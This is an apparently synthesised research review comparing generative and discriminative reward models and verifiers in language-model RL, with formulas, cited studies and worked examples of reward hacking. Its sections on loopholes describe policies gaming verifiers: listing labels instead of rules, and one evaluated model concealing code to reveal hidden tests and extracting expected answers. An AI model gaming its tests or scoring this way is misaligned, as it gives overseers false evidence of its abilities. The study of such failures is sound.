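# Generative and discriminative reward models: resistance to exploitation and performance beyond the training data

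## Reward models, verifiers and how they fail

A large language model first learns to predict text. Developers then usually train it further with reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model generates answers and updates to its weights make the higher-reward answers more probable. A *reward model* is a learned model that scores answers, either to supply this reward or to pick the best of several finished answers. A *verifier* is a program or model that judges whether an answer is correct, with or without a reference answer to compare it with. The terms overlap, since a learned verifier whose verdicts are used as rewards in training is also a reward model, and many papers treat them as synonyms.

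Every scorer makes mistakes, and RL tends to amplify them. Researchers disagree about which designs best resist this. One popular answer is that a verifier should write out its reasoning and itself be trained with RL. The evidence for this is mixed, partly because papers test different things under the same names.

### The training loop

The model in training is the *policy*. At each step the policy samples answers to a batch of prompts, the scorer assigns each answer a reward, and the RL algorithm adjusts the policy's weights so that answers with above-average reward become more likely. The next step starts from the changed policy. In symbols, a prompt $x$ comes from a prompt distribution $D$, the policy $\pi_\theta$ with weights $\theta$ produces an answer $y$, and training maximises

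$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D,\ y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\,[R(x,y)],$$

the average reward over the policy's own answers. True quality appears nowhere in that expression.

GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a common RL method for reasoning models, samples a group of answers to the same prompt. It calculates each answer's *advantage* by subtracting the group's mean reward from the answer's reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. The advantage determines how strongly the update raises or lowers the answer's probability. In a group of eight answers with rewards of 0 or 1, an accepted answer has an advantage of about 2.5 if it is the only one accepted, but about 0.5 if six are accepted. So when the scorer accepts only one answer to a hard prompt, that answer changes the policy a lot, even if the scorer was wrong to accept it.

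Scorers that only compare answers in pairs can be used in the same loop. In online DPO (direct preference optimization), the policy generates two answers, the scorer picks one, and the update raises the probability of the chosen answer relative to the other.

### Four kinds of scorer

*Hand-written rules* are the simplest. For a mathematics problem with a known solution, a program extracts the final answer and checks it against the reference; for code, it runs tests. Three numbers describe the errors of any scorer that accepts or rejects answers. *Precision* is the share of accepted answers that are correct. *Recall* is the share of correct answers that the scorer accepts. The *false positive rate* is the share of wrong answers that it accepts. Rules for mathematics tend to have high precision but be too strict. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) found precision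 above 99% but average recall of only 86%, so about one in seven correct answers received no reward. Rules usually reject a correct answer because it is written in an unexpected form. *Trust but Verify!* (V, Rathee and Anand, 2025) gives the example of "2 hours" and "120 minutes".

A *scalar reward model* is a language model with a different last layer. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, describe the usual construction: developers replace the layer that predicts the next token with a linear layer that returns one number, $r(x,y)$. The training data typically consist of pairs in which an annotator preferred answer $y_a$ to answer $y_b$. The Bradley-Terry model, a standard statistical model of paired comparisons, turns two scores into a probability that $y_a$ wins, $\sigma(r(x,y_a) - r(x,y_b))$, where $\sigma(t) = 1/(1+e^{-t})$ maps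 any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training then minimises

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_a) - r(x,y_b)\big).$$

Only the difference between the scores matters. Scores of 2.0 and 0.5 give $\sigma(1.5)$, about 0.82, and a loss of 0.20. Scores of 102.0 and 100.5 give exactly the same, so a single score from such a model has no absolute meaning. (Where the labels mark single answers as right or wrong, developers use an ordinary classification loss instead, and the output becomes a probability of correctness.)

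An *answer-only judge* leaves the language model's architecture alone. Developers put instructions, the prompt and both answers into one text and have the model predict a single token, "A" or "B". When the first answer is the better one, the loss is the usual one for next-token prediction:

$$-\log \pi(\text{A} \mid \text{prompt}, y_a, y_b).$$

A judge that puts 0.82 on "A" expresses the same preference as the scalar model above and has the same loss, 0.20. The match is exact because, when the judge divides its probability between "A" and "B" alone, the probability of "A" is $\sigma(Z_a - Z_b)$, where $Z_a$ and $Z_b$ are the raw outputs for the two tokens. *GRAM* (Wang, Gan and colleagues, 2025) builds on this identity. It trains a judge with label smoothing, which moves a small fraction $\epsilon$ of the target probability onto the wrong token, and shows that the resulting loss is the Bradley-Terry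 loss plus a penalty $\epsilon(Z_a - Z_b)$ on large margins.

The remaining difference is that the scalar model scores each answer separately, while the judge takes both as input at once, so its verdict can depend on their order. Wang and colleagues run the judge twice, with the answers swapped, and average the two probabilities. Developers can also have a judge grade one answer at a time and use the probability of a token such as "yes" as the score.

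A *reasoning judge* writes an analysis first and a verdict after it. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, write the two steps as

$$z \sim v(\cdot \mid x, y_a, y_b), \qquad I \sim v(\cdot \mid x, y_a, y_b, z),$$

where $v$ is the judge, $z$ the analysis and $I$ the verdict. Here the choice of loss is less obvious, because preference data contain verdicts and no analyses. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains a model to reproduce given labels or texts, requires example analyses, often from a stronger model. RL gets by with the verdicts alone: the judge samples its own analyses, and those that end in the right verdict earn reward. Either way the verdict can change from one sample to the next, and each score costs a whole passage of text.

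### What "discriminative" and "generative" mean

Papers disagree on which of these designs are discriminative and which are generative. They all call the scalar reward model discriminative and the reasoning judge generative, but they classify the answer-only judge differently. Wang and colleagues call it generative, as do Raychev and colleagues, and Pan, Liang and Lin (2026), in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, put it in a "probability-based" branch of the generative family. Huang and colleagues call xVerify discriminative, although it is a language model, because it gives its verdict without any reasoning. Liu and colleagues define generative reward models as those that produce explicit critiques, which leaves it unclear how to classify the answer-only judge.

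Wang and colleagues find that generative models judge unfamiliar data better, while Huang and colleagues find that discriminative verifiers resist exploitation better. These findings are compatible. They look like a trade-off only because the papers use different labels for the better performer, which in both cases is an answer-only judge. Wang and colleagues compare it with a scalar model, and Huang and colleagues compare it with reasoning judges. Neither comparison tests a scalar reward model against a reasoning judge.

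### Reward hacking

In *reward hacking*, the policy's reward rises while the quality it is meant to measure stalls or falls. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) lists several mechanisms under the term: exploiting the errors of a learned reward model, passing the visible tests without solving the task, tampering with the software that runs the tests, and neglecting qualities that nobody measures. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (2026) separates tampering from a subtler failure, in which an output passes the verifier's check but misses the point of the task. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) describe a case of this subtler failure in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*. After RL, models asked to infer a general rule from labelled examples often just list each example's label, and the verifier accepts the list because it checks only the labels.

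Moya and colleagues also explain, with very little machinery, how reward can rise as correctness falls. Assume a verifier that accepts every correct answer and also some wrong ones, which they call accepted errors. Let $p_G$ be the probability that the policy gives a correct answer and $p_H$ the probability that it gives an accepted error. The average reward is $p = p_G + p_H$. Training pushes up the sum, and the split between the parts has no effect on it. With $q$ as the share of accepted errors among all accepted answers, correctness equals $p(1-q)$, and it falls whenever

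$$p\,\dot q > (1-q)\,\dot p,$$

where the dots mark rates of change during training. In words, correctness falls when the loss from a worsening mix outruns the gain from rising acceptance.

An example with invented numbers shows how this affects an accurate judge. Suppose a test set holds 1,000 answers, half of them correct, and the judge accepts all 500 correct answers and 50 of the wrong ones. Its *static accuracy*, the share of correct judgments on a fixed test set, is 95%. Its recall is 100%, its precision 91% and its false positive rate 10%. Suppose also that the 50 accepted errors share a feature, such as an appeal to a theorem that does not apply. At the start of training, the policy answers correctly 30% of the time and produces the bad appeal 2% of the time, and the judge rejects everything else, so the average reward is 0.32. RL reinforces both kinds of accepted answer. If training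 ends with 20% correct answers and 70% bad appeals, the average reward has risen to 0.90 while the share of correct answers has fallen by a third. The judge has not changed and its static accuracy is still 95%, but its accuracy on the policy's own answers has fallen from 98% to 30%.

Had the policy never produced the bad appeal, the flaw would have stayed harmless, since RL can only reinforce what the policy samples.

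Moya and colleagues prove that the training logs would not reveal the problem, because the record of prompts, answers and verdicts looks statistically the same whether or not the accepted answers are correct. Detecting it takes some outside information about correctness, so experimenters check the training reward against a more trusted judgment, called a *gold reward*. Huang and colleagues used OpenAI's model GPT-4o for this, on 1,000 training prompts at each checkpoint. Their fine-tuned reasoning judge had beaten its base model in both precision and recall on static tests. When it was used in training, its reward tracked the gold reward for about 450 iterations, then rose sharply while the gold reward fell steeply.

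Hacking and real progress can also happen together. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports medical training runs in which the verifier checked answers against lists of criteria. With a weak verifier, the policy's score on HealthBench, an outside benchmark, rose until step 200, then lost a quarter of that gain by step 450. With a strong verifier, the score was still rising at the last checkpoint. The weak verifier would have looked successful if training had stopped at step 200, so the length of a training run matters a great deal when a study reports no hacking.

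### Unfamiliar data and the policy's own drift

People who call a reward model brittle may mean that it fails on out-of-distribution data or that it fails under policy-induced shift. *Out-of-distribution data* differ in source, task or difficulty from the reward model's training data. For example, a model trained on preferences between chat replies may grade competition mathematics badly. *Policy-induced shift* is the change in the answers a reward model receives because the policy is training against it, and it can cause failures even when the prompts stay the same.

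Pan and colleagues explain how far the answers drift by the size of the answer space. With a vocabulary of $|V|$ tokens and answers of up to $H$ tokens, the number of possible answers grows as $|V|^H$, so any training set covers only a tiny fraction of them. As the policy changes, its answers move further from the training set, and the reward model has to extrapolate.

A benchmark average fairly describes a reward model's errors on a new task, where nothing selects for those errors. Training a policy against the reward model makes the errors that earn reward more frequent. A reward model with a low average error rate can therefore still be exploited if the policy can learn to produce outputs that trigger the remaining errors.

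In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) define the exposure of each type of wrong answer as the rate at which the starting policy produces it multiplied by the rate at which the judge accepts it. Multiplying exposure by the 256 answers in each training step gives the expected number of undeserved rewards per step. An error that the judge accepts 90% of the time but the policy produces once in a thousand answers earns about 0.2 rewards per step. One that the judge accepts 60% of the time and the policy produces once in fifty answers earns about 3, so it should take over first. In all 12 main runs where exploitation occurred, the first type of error to take over was the one with the highest exposure. It had the highest false positive rate in only 6. Static accuracy was an even worse predictor. Of two related judges, the one with the higher static accuracy (0.979 against 0.933)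 was exploited in all three runs on hard problems, and the other in one of three.

Lyu and colleagues taught the policy the bad answers beforehand, because their small model (1.5 billion parameters) almost never produced them on its own. Without this preparation, they saw no exploitation within 300 steps. The result is therefore much better evidence of which flaw a policy finds first than of how often policies find flaws in ordinary training.

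A reward model that scores well on unfamiliar data may still be exploited when a policy is trained against it. Extrapolating well may help, since the model should then make fewer errors on the kinds of outputs the policy learns to produce. But generalization to new tasks and resistance to exploitation need separate tests. A fixed benchmark can test the first, while the second requires training a policy against the reward model and also scoring its outputs with a gold reward.

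### One claim, three design choices

The abstract of *RL Tango* (May 2025), a paper on training a policy and a reasoning judge in alternation, describes current verifiers as either fixed (rules or frozen pretrained models) or discriminative models trained by SFT. It says such designs are "susceptible to reward hacking and generalize poorly beyond their training distributions". A generative verifier trained by RL alongside the policy is supposed to be more robust and generalise better.

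That recommendation bundles three choices:

- the form of the output: a bare score or verdict, or written reasoning that leads to one;
- the training signal: SFT on given labels or texts, or RL on the verifier's own samples;
- whether the verifier stays frozen while the policy trains, or receives updates along with it.

*RL Tango* argues separately for having the verifier write its judgments, training it with RL, and training it jointly with the policy. Written judgments are sampled, which adds randomness to the reward and should make it harder to exploit. RL should build stronger reasoning than imitation does, and so carry over better to new problems. Joint training lets the verifier see the policy's answers as they change. This last argument directly addresses policy-induced shift, while the one about RL mostly concerns unfamiliar data. The argument from randomness looks the weakest, because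 RL maximises average reward, and a judge that accepts a certain wrong answer six times in ten still gives that answer an average reward of 0.6.

These choices can be made separately, and existing systems combine them in other ways. PRIME, an earlier method that *RL Tango* criticises, updates its verifier during the policy's training, but the verifier returns numerical scores and is trained by SFT. Raychev and colleagues train reasoning judges by RL and then freeze them. The fine-tuned judge of Huang and colleagues writes out its reasoning, but it was trained by SFT and stayed frozen.

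Comparisons between such systems rarely change only one factor. *RL Tango* and PRIME both update the verifier, but they differ in both output form and training signal, so a gap between their results could come from either. Raychev and colleagues also change two factors at once when they compare reasoning judges trained by RL with answer-only judges trained by SFT. They present the result as a contrast between two practical recipes and do not claim to have isolated the effect of reasoning.

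## Rule-based verifiers

*RL Tango* lists fixed rules among the verifiers that policies exploit and that generalise poorly. For mathematics, only the criticism about generalisation fits well, because rules reject many correct answers in unfamiliar forms but accept almost no wrong ones. Wrong answers more often pass unit tests for code and other rules that check only part of a task.

### From answer to reward

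A mathematics verifier computes a reward for a solution in three steps. It extracts the final answer, converts it into a standard form and compares it with the reference answer. If a solution ends by giving a perimeter of "$14 + 7\sqrt{2}$ inches", extraction should return only the expression. Conversion usually relies on SymPy, a Python library for symbolic algebra, which stores the expression as `7*sqrt(2) + 14`. The comparison checks whether this equals the reference, either symbolically or numerically.

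A grader can miss a correct answer at any of these steps. *Fixing Open LLM Leaderboard with Math-Verify* (2025), from the model-hosting company Hugging Face, documents such errors in the grader of a public ranking of language models. The grader required every solution to end with one fixed sentence, so it found no answer in "So it's 1/9". It could not parse "100%", and it treated 1/3 and 0.333333 as different numbers. Hugging Face then regraded all 3,751 models with a new checker called Math-Verify. The average model's number of correct answers rose by 61, out of 1,324 problems. DeepSeek's models usually put the final answer in a LaTeX box that the old grader could not read, so their scores almost tripled.

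That grader produced benchmark scores, but developers use the same kind of program to compute training rewards. PyTorch's reinforcement-learning library includes a mathematics reward that compares answers symbolically if the user has installed Math-Verify. Otherwise, it strips whitespace and compares the two strings. Two training runs with identical code could therefore reward different answers if only one has Math-Verify installed.

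For code, the verifier runs the policy's program on a set of inputs and compares the outputs with the expected ones. Programs that behave alike earn the same reward even if their code differs, which removes most formatting problems. But tests cover only some inputs. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) reports that MBPP, a common collection of short Python exercises, has an average of 3.1 tests per task. A program that passes its task's tests but fails on other inputs still earns full reward. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) points out that if a verifier takes printed output as evidence of correctness, a program may earn reward without implementing the function at all.

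### Correct answers that the rules reject

Huang and colleagues measured the errors of rule-based mathematical verifiers on 8,000 labelled answers. They drew 1,000 problems from each of four datasets used for RL, collected two model-written answers to each problem, and had GPT-4o label whether each answer matched the reference. GPT-4o's labels agreed closely with those of two human annotators on a sample of 1,000 answers (Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.93).

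Three rule-based verifiers had precision of about 99% or higher on all four datasets when checking answers from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, a strong reasoning model. The table gives their recall and the results of a separate test on WebInstruct-Verified, which covers physics, finance and other subjects.

| Verifier | MATH | DeepscaleR | ORZ-Math | Skywork-OR1 | Mean of the four | WebInstruct-Verified |
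|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VERL | 0.92 | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.35 |
| Qwen-Math | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.86 | 0.92 | 0.58 |
| Math-Verify | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.93 | 0.47 |

The average recall of 86% that Huang and colleagues emphasise matches that of the VERL verifier, which mostly compares strings. The other two verifiers parse LaTeX and miss only about half as many correct answers, so better software fixes a good part of the problem, but not all of it. Even Math-Verify rejects one in eight correct answers on Skywork-OR1 and more than half on WebInstruct-Verified.

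Some of the rejected answers differ from the reference only in notation. For a problem about intersecting diagonals, the reference was $C_n^4$ and the model's answer was $\frac{n(n-1)(n-2)(n-3)}{24}$, which is the same number. Others can be recognized as correct only in the context of the question. When the answer should be an angle, 45° matches a reference of $\pi/4$, but a program that compares only the two expressions can't determine that the answer should be an angle.

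Recall also falls as the policy gets stronger. Math-Verify's recall averaged 92% on answers from two long-reasoning models and was higher on answers from weaker models. Huang and colleagues attribute this to the rules more often misjudging answers to problems that only the stronger models solve.

Rejecting correct answers is a failure under distribution shift. Rules have no training data, but their programmers wrote them with certain forms of answer in mind, and harder problems and better policies produce other forms. The failure is not reward hacking, because a policy gains nothing from a correct answer that the verifier rejects. The reward understates the policy's quality, and training pushes the policy away from the forms that the verifier rejects.

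That push also does harm. Suppose four of the eight answers in a GRPO group are correct, but the rules reject one of the four because it says 45° instead of $\pi/4$. Three answers then earn reward, and the rejected correct answer gets an advantage of about −0.8, the same as the wrong ones. The harm is temporary if the policy can learn to write $\pi/4$. But if the rules reject every correct answer in the group, all eight rewards and advantages are zero, and the policy learns nothing from the problem. The problems lost this way are likely to be the ones with complicated answers, which are the most useful for training a strong policy.

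### Rules first, then a model

Huang and colleagues recovered some of the lost answers with a *hybrid verifier*. The rules check every answer, and a language model then checks only those the rules reject. An answer earns reward if either accepts it.

The model was DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small reasoning judge that had not been trained for this task. On its own, it had a recall of 77% on DeepscaleR, compared with 94% for Math-Verify, because small models tend to overthink easy cases. But it accepted half of the correct answers that Math-Verify had rejected, which raised the combined recall to 97%.

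They then trained a 7-billion-parameter model, Qwen2.5-7B, on DeepscaleR using GRPO. Its average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks reached 57.3% with the hybrid verifier and 55.0% with the rules alone, but training with the hybrid took 25.7% longer. Both averages come from the best checkpoint of a run. The hybrid raised accuracy on the AIME 2024 competition from 15.3% to 20.4% but barely changed it on OlympiadBench. On WebInstruct-Verified, where the rules miss far more correct answers, training with a hybrid that used a different judge led by 3.6 points on a test of graduate-level science questions. This fits the explanation that the hybrid helps by restoring rewards for correct answers that the rules reject.

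The hybrid also accepts whatever the judge wrongly accepts. On DeepscaleR, wrong answers made up 0.5% of the accepted answers under the rules and 1.4% under the hybrid. In this run the extra errors did no visible harm, and the training reward stayed close to GPT-4o's judgment. But when the researchers used their own fine-tuned judge instead, the policy learned to exploit it. A hybrid is therefore about as resistant to exploitation as its judge, even though the rules still make most of the decisions.

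### Learning from a verifier that accepts errors

Moya and colleagues give a condition under which reward rises while correctness falls. They also work out what makes $q$, the share of errors among accepted answers, grow when such a verifier stays fixed.

Let $\bar s_G$, $\bar s_H$ and $\bar s_N$ be the gradients of the log-probabilities of correct answers, accepted errors and rejected answers. Each is the direction in which a small change to the policy's weights most quickly makes that kind of answer more likely. With $p$ as the average reward and $z = \log(p_H/p_G)$ as the log-odds of an accepted error against a correct answer,

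$$\dot z = p(1-p)\left[(\bar s_H - \bar s_G)^\top(\bar s_G - \bar s_N) + q\,\lVert \bar s_H - \bar s_G\rVert^2\right].$$

The term with $q$ is never negative. Accepted errors contribute to each update in proportion to how common they already are, so they tend to make themselves more common. The other term can have either sign. It is positive when changes that favour correct answers over rejected ones favour accepted errors even more. For example, if learning to produce code that runs helped accepted but incorrect programs more than correct ones, the share of errors would grow. If the term is negative and large enough, the share shrinks.

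The initial share of errors among accepted answers therefore matters a lot. Moya and colleagues varied this share in simulations of a simple one-step choice problem. At 10%, reward and correctness both improved. At 30%, correctness improved for a while and then declined, and at 50% it declined throughout.

The training record does not show which of the answers accepted by the verifier are wrong, so an update meant to suppress errors may suppress correct answers instead. Moya and colleagues prove that no correction computed from this record alone can guarantee fewer accepted errors without risking the suppression of correct answers. The result covers common safeguards such as penalties on large changes to the policy.

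Their remedy is to *audit* some accepted answers, which means obtaining the true label from outside the verifier. The weights $\theta$ then follow

$$\dot\theta = g_R - \lambda P_\perp \nabla p_{H_A},$$

where $g_R$ is the gradient of the average reward, $p_{H_A}$ is the probability of the errors that audits have found, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the correction. Simply pushing $p_{H_A}$ down could also push down similar correct answers. The projection $P_\perp$ therefore removes the part of the correction that lies along $g_R$, so that at each instant acceptance keeps growing at its previous rate. Since every accepted answer is either correct or an error, whatever probability the correction takes from the errors goes to correct answers.

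They tested this on Qwen2-0.5B, a small language model, with a task of replacing digits according to given rules. The verifier checked only the last two digits, and every prompt contained a hint with the right ending but the wrong beginning, so copying the hint earned full reward. After GRPO, the verifier accepted 99.4% of the answers on test prompts, but only 2.2% were correct. Auditing all accepted answers raised the share of correct answers to 97.2%, and auditing a random quarter of them raised it to 95.2%.

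The experiment shows that a modest number of true labels can reverse severe hacking, but in a setting that makes both the hacking and its correction easy. The policy had already learned to copy the hint before RL began, all the errors were of one kind, and the audits were never wrong. The theory also assumes that the verifier accepts every correct answer, whereas the mathematical rules above reject some. The policy may then stop giving those answers, so fewer accepted errors need not mean more correct answers.

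### Loopholes in tests and scoring rules

Moya and colleagues take their example of models that list labels from *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, by Helff and colleagues. In its tasks, a model is given descriptions of trains, told which ones travel east, and asked to state a general rule. If train0 has a red car and goes east while train1 has a blue car and goes west, a good answer is that trains with a red car go east. A model can take a shortcut by writing that train0 is eastbound and train1 is westbound. A verifier that checks only whether the answer assigns the right labels accepts both answers.

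Helff and colleagues detect the shortcut by renaming the trains and rechecking the same answer. An answer that states a rule about red cars still passes, but one that lists names fails. GPT-5-nano took the shortcut on 368 of 1,000 tasks and GPT-5 on 4, while GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 never did. Some answers looked like rules but were long lists of individual car names joined by "or".

The comparison between models is weak evidence that RL causes this, because Helff and colleagues can only presume how OpenAI trained its models, and two Olmo models trained with RL took no shortcuts. Their training experiment is much stronger evidence. They trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter Olmo-3 model for about 500 steps, one rewarded by the label check and the other by the renamed check. In the copy rewarded by the label check, the two scores rose together until about step 250. The label score then kept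 climbing while the renamed score levelled off, and the gap reached about 3.5 points out of 10. The copy rewarded by the renamed check showed almost no gap.

Both verifiers in this experiment were fixed programs. The repair was a better rule, with no learned judge and no updates during training. This is evidence against the idea that fixed verifiers are exploitable because they are fixed.

Loopholes of this kind do not always grow during training. Zhang trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B on 250 MBPP tasks, using either the original tests or a much larger set, about 105 per task, as the reward. Each reward was used in five runs of 400 steps, and Zhang fixed the main analyses in advance. The original tests often rewarded programs that failed the larger set, and a manual audit found that about 48% of these programs were actually wrong. Random errors average out over many samples, but a weak test suite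 accepts the same wrong program every time. On new tasks, however, the models trained on the original tests scored only 0.2 percentage points lower than those trained on the larger set. The share of rewarded errors was at its long-run level from the first steps and did not grow, even when Zhang doubled the length of training. The untrained model already made the same mistakes, so RL seems to have kept them without teaching new ones. Zhang does not extend these findings to larger models.

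*Wrong the Same Way* (Li, Pandey and Chen, 2026) offers a possible reason for such disagreements. It proposes that the effect of a verifier's errors depends on how many prompts the verifier accepts the same wrong answer for. A policy uses one set of weights for all prompts, so rewarding an answer on one prompt makes it more likely on others, and each rejection makes it less likely again. A wrong answer should therefore fade if the verifier accepts it on almost no other prompts, but it can spread if the verifier accepts it on all of them.

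Li and colleagues tested this with a tiny transformer on 64 single-digit multiplication problems. The verifier always accepted exactly one wrong answer per problem, so its false positive rate stayed constant, and only the number of problems sharing that answer varied. Before RL, about 13% of accepted answers were wrong. After RL, this share fell to 2.5% when each problem accepted a different wrong answer, but averaged 16% when all of them accepted the same one. The 16% average depends heavily on one run out of ten, and the median was 11%. With a learning rate three times as high, the share rose in all ten runs, by about 60 percentage points on average. When each problem had its own parameters, the number of problems sharing an error made almost no difference.

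The hypothesis fits the two studies above. Listing labels passes on every train problem, whereas the wrong programs Zhang found were specific to their tasks, and all 55 in the largest group of errors were distinct. But a toy model with about 100,000 parameters is very different from either of these cases, and Li and colleagues present the idea only as a hypothesis. If it holds, developers should look hardest for answers that would pass on many prompts, such as an empty list or a copied hint. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* recommends searching for such faults before training by fuzzing the verifier, which means feeding it many generated inputs to see what it wrongly accepts.

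Much stronger models also exploit flaws in fixed scoring. In June 2026, METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on a suite of software tasks to estimate its *time horizon*, the length of task the model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person needs. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same setup. In one task, it concealed code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests, and in another it extracted source code containing the expected answer.

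The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR scored these attempts. Counting them as failures gave a time horizon of 11.3 hours, counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours, and leaving them out gave 71 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR does not consider any of these figures a robust measurement.

The scores in this evaluation were not used to train the model. The results show that a strong model will exploit fixed scoring when it finds a way, but not how the model came to do so. METR notes that the wording of prompts and instructions can affect how often models do this. If the same scoring were the reward in training, RL would reinforce every cheating attempt that the scorer failed to catch.

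## Frozen scalar reward models

Developers usually train a scalar reward model for tasks such as giving advice or summarising, where a program can't check the output against a reference as it can in mathematics. They train the model once on preference pairs, freeze it, and use its scores as the reward. According to *RL Tango*, such models are easy for policies to exploit and generalise poorly. Much evidence supports both criticisms, but several remedies reduce the exploitation while keeping the model scalar and frozen, which weakens the case for abandoning the design.

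### Scores far from the training data

A scalar reward model gives a score to any text, but its training constrains that score only for texts similar to those in the preference pairs. For other texts, the score depends on how the network extrapolates, and it can be far too high.

RL makes answers with mistakenly high scores more frequent. *Best-of-n selection*, which samples $n$ answers and keeps the one with the highest score, also tends to pick them, especially when $n$ is large.

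*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) gives an example in which a reward model put a wrong answer in the 99.8th percentile of all the answers it had scored. The answer was long and worked through several steps, but it did not follow the required format. A separate score, designed to detect unfamiliar answers, flagged it as out-of-distribution.

Larger models have the same problem. *HARVE* (2026) tests eight open scalar reward models, with 0.6 to 20 billion parameters, on pairs of a good answer and a "hacked" one. Depending on the model, the good answer scored higher in 67.5% to 84.1% of pairs on average. Several models did worse than chance in some categories of attack, and the 20-billion-parameter model did worse than several smaller ones in most categories.

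### How gold reward rises and falls

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human annotators because human labels were too expensive. Its scores served as the gold reward, and they used its preferences to label 100,000 pairs of answers. They then trained smaller *proxy* models on these pairs, optimised a policy against each proxy, and tracked how the proxy and gold scores changed as the policy moved away from its starting point.

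They measured the policy's distance from its starting point $\pi_0$ by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence,

$$\mathrm{KL} = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D,\ y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}\right],$$

which is zero when the two policies are identical and grows as the new policy favours answers that the old one rarely gave. With $d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$ and the starting policy's gold reward set to zero, two formulas fitted the results:

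$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d).$$

The coefficients $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the proxy and on the method. A larger $\beta$ makes the gold reward turn down sooner.

For best-of-$n$ selection, the standard formula for the distance is $\mathrm{KL} = \log n - (n-1)/n$. The table gives a worked example of the first law, using the invented values $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.4$.

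| $n$ | KL | $d$ | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.54 |
| 12 | 1.57 | 1.25 | 0.625 |
| 100 | 3.62 | 1.90 | 0.46 |
| 1,400 | 6.24 | 2.50 | 0.00 |
| 10,000 | 8.21 | 2.87 | −0.42 |

The gain peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta = 1.25$, which corresponds to choosing the highest-scoring of about 12 answers. It falls to zero at $d = \alpha/\beta = 2.5$, where the answer chosen from 1,400 has a much higher proxy score than a random one but is no better on average.

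The RL curve falls more slowly. With the same invented values, it peaks at $d \approx 4.5$ and returns to zero at $d \approx 12$. But RL also needs far more KL than best-of-$n$ to achieve the same improvement, so the slower fall does not make it safer. When Gao and colleagues plotted gold reward against proxy reward instead, the two methods looked much more alike. The RL formula can't hold very close to the starting policy, because its slope there is infinite. They chose the best-of-$n$ formula using data up to $n = 1{,}000$, and it then predicted the results up to $n = 60{,}000$.

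Random noise in the proxy would not explain the fall. Suppose the proxy score is the gold reward $X$ plus independent noise $Z$, both normally distributed with mean zero. Among answers with proxy score $s$, the average gold reward is

$$s \cdot \frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X) + \mathrm{Var}(Z)}.$$

If the variances are equal, half of any increase in proxy score is real. Gold reward would rise more slowly than the proxy, but never fall. Since it did fall, the proxy's errors can't all be of this kind. Some answers must score highly while being worse than the ones they replace.

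Proxies resisted optimisation better when they were larger or trained on more data, although those trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely beat chance. Gao and colleagues compared policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters, and both reached their peak gold reward at almost the same KL divergence. The gold reward also came from a reward model, so any flaw it shared with the proxies counted as quality, and the experiment may understate over-optimisation.

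Over-optimisation also occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) finds that the over-optimisation formula for RL also fits methods that train the policy directly on preference pairs, when GPT-4's preferences replace the gold reward.

### Limiting the distance

The oldest remedy is to subtract a *KL penalty* from the reward, so that the policy maximises

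$$\mathbb{E}[R(x,y)] - \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}.$$

The penalty limits how far the policy moves but does not correct the reward model's errors. Gao and colleagues found that the gold reward depended only on how far the policy had moved, whatever the value of $\lambda$, so the penalty had the same effect on gold reward as stopping early. They warn that this result may be sensitive to the training settings.

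In the worked example, the ideal penalty would hold the policy at the peak, $d = 1.25$. But developers can't locate that peak without a gold reward. If they set the penalty too high, they lose improvements that the reward model would have judged correctly.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, ask how large a KL budget a given amount of preference data can support. Their theoretical model treats the gold rewards of possible answers as independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. With $M$ comparisons, the data cover at most $2M$ answers, and there is no information about the rest. Even a perfect learner can therefore do no better than pick the best of the answers covered. If a fraction $p$ of all answers suits a given prompt, a policy with KL budget $K$ can gain at most

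$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}.$$

Once $K$ exceeds the logarithm, a larger budget no longer raises this ceiling, so Aouad and colleagues recommend a budget that grows like $\log(pM)$. More data raises the ceiling very slowly. With $p = 1$, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises it by only 37%.

Aouad and colleagues tested the dependence on $M$ with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. For the smallest proxy, a curve in $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gold reward, compared with 99.0% for $\log M$ and 80.3% for $\sqrt{M}$. The evidence for very slow growth is therefore much stronger than the evidence for the exact formula. They only selected or reweighted answers from a fixed policy and did not train one by RL, which can reach answers that the starting policy would almost never produce.

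### Ensembles

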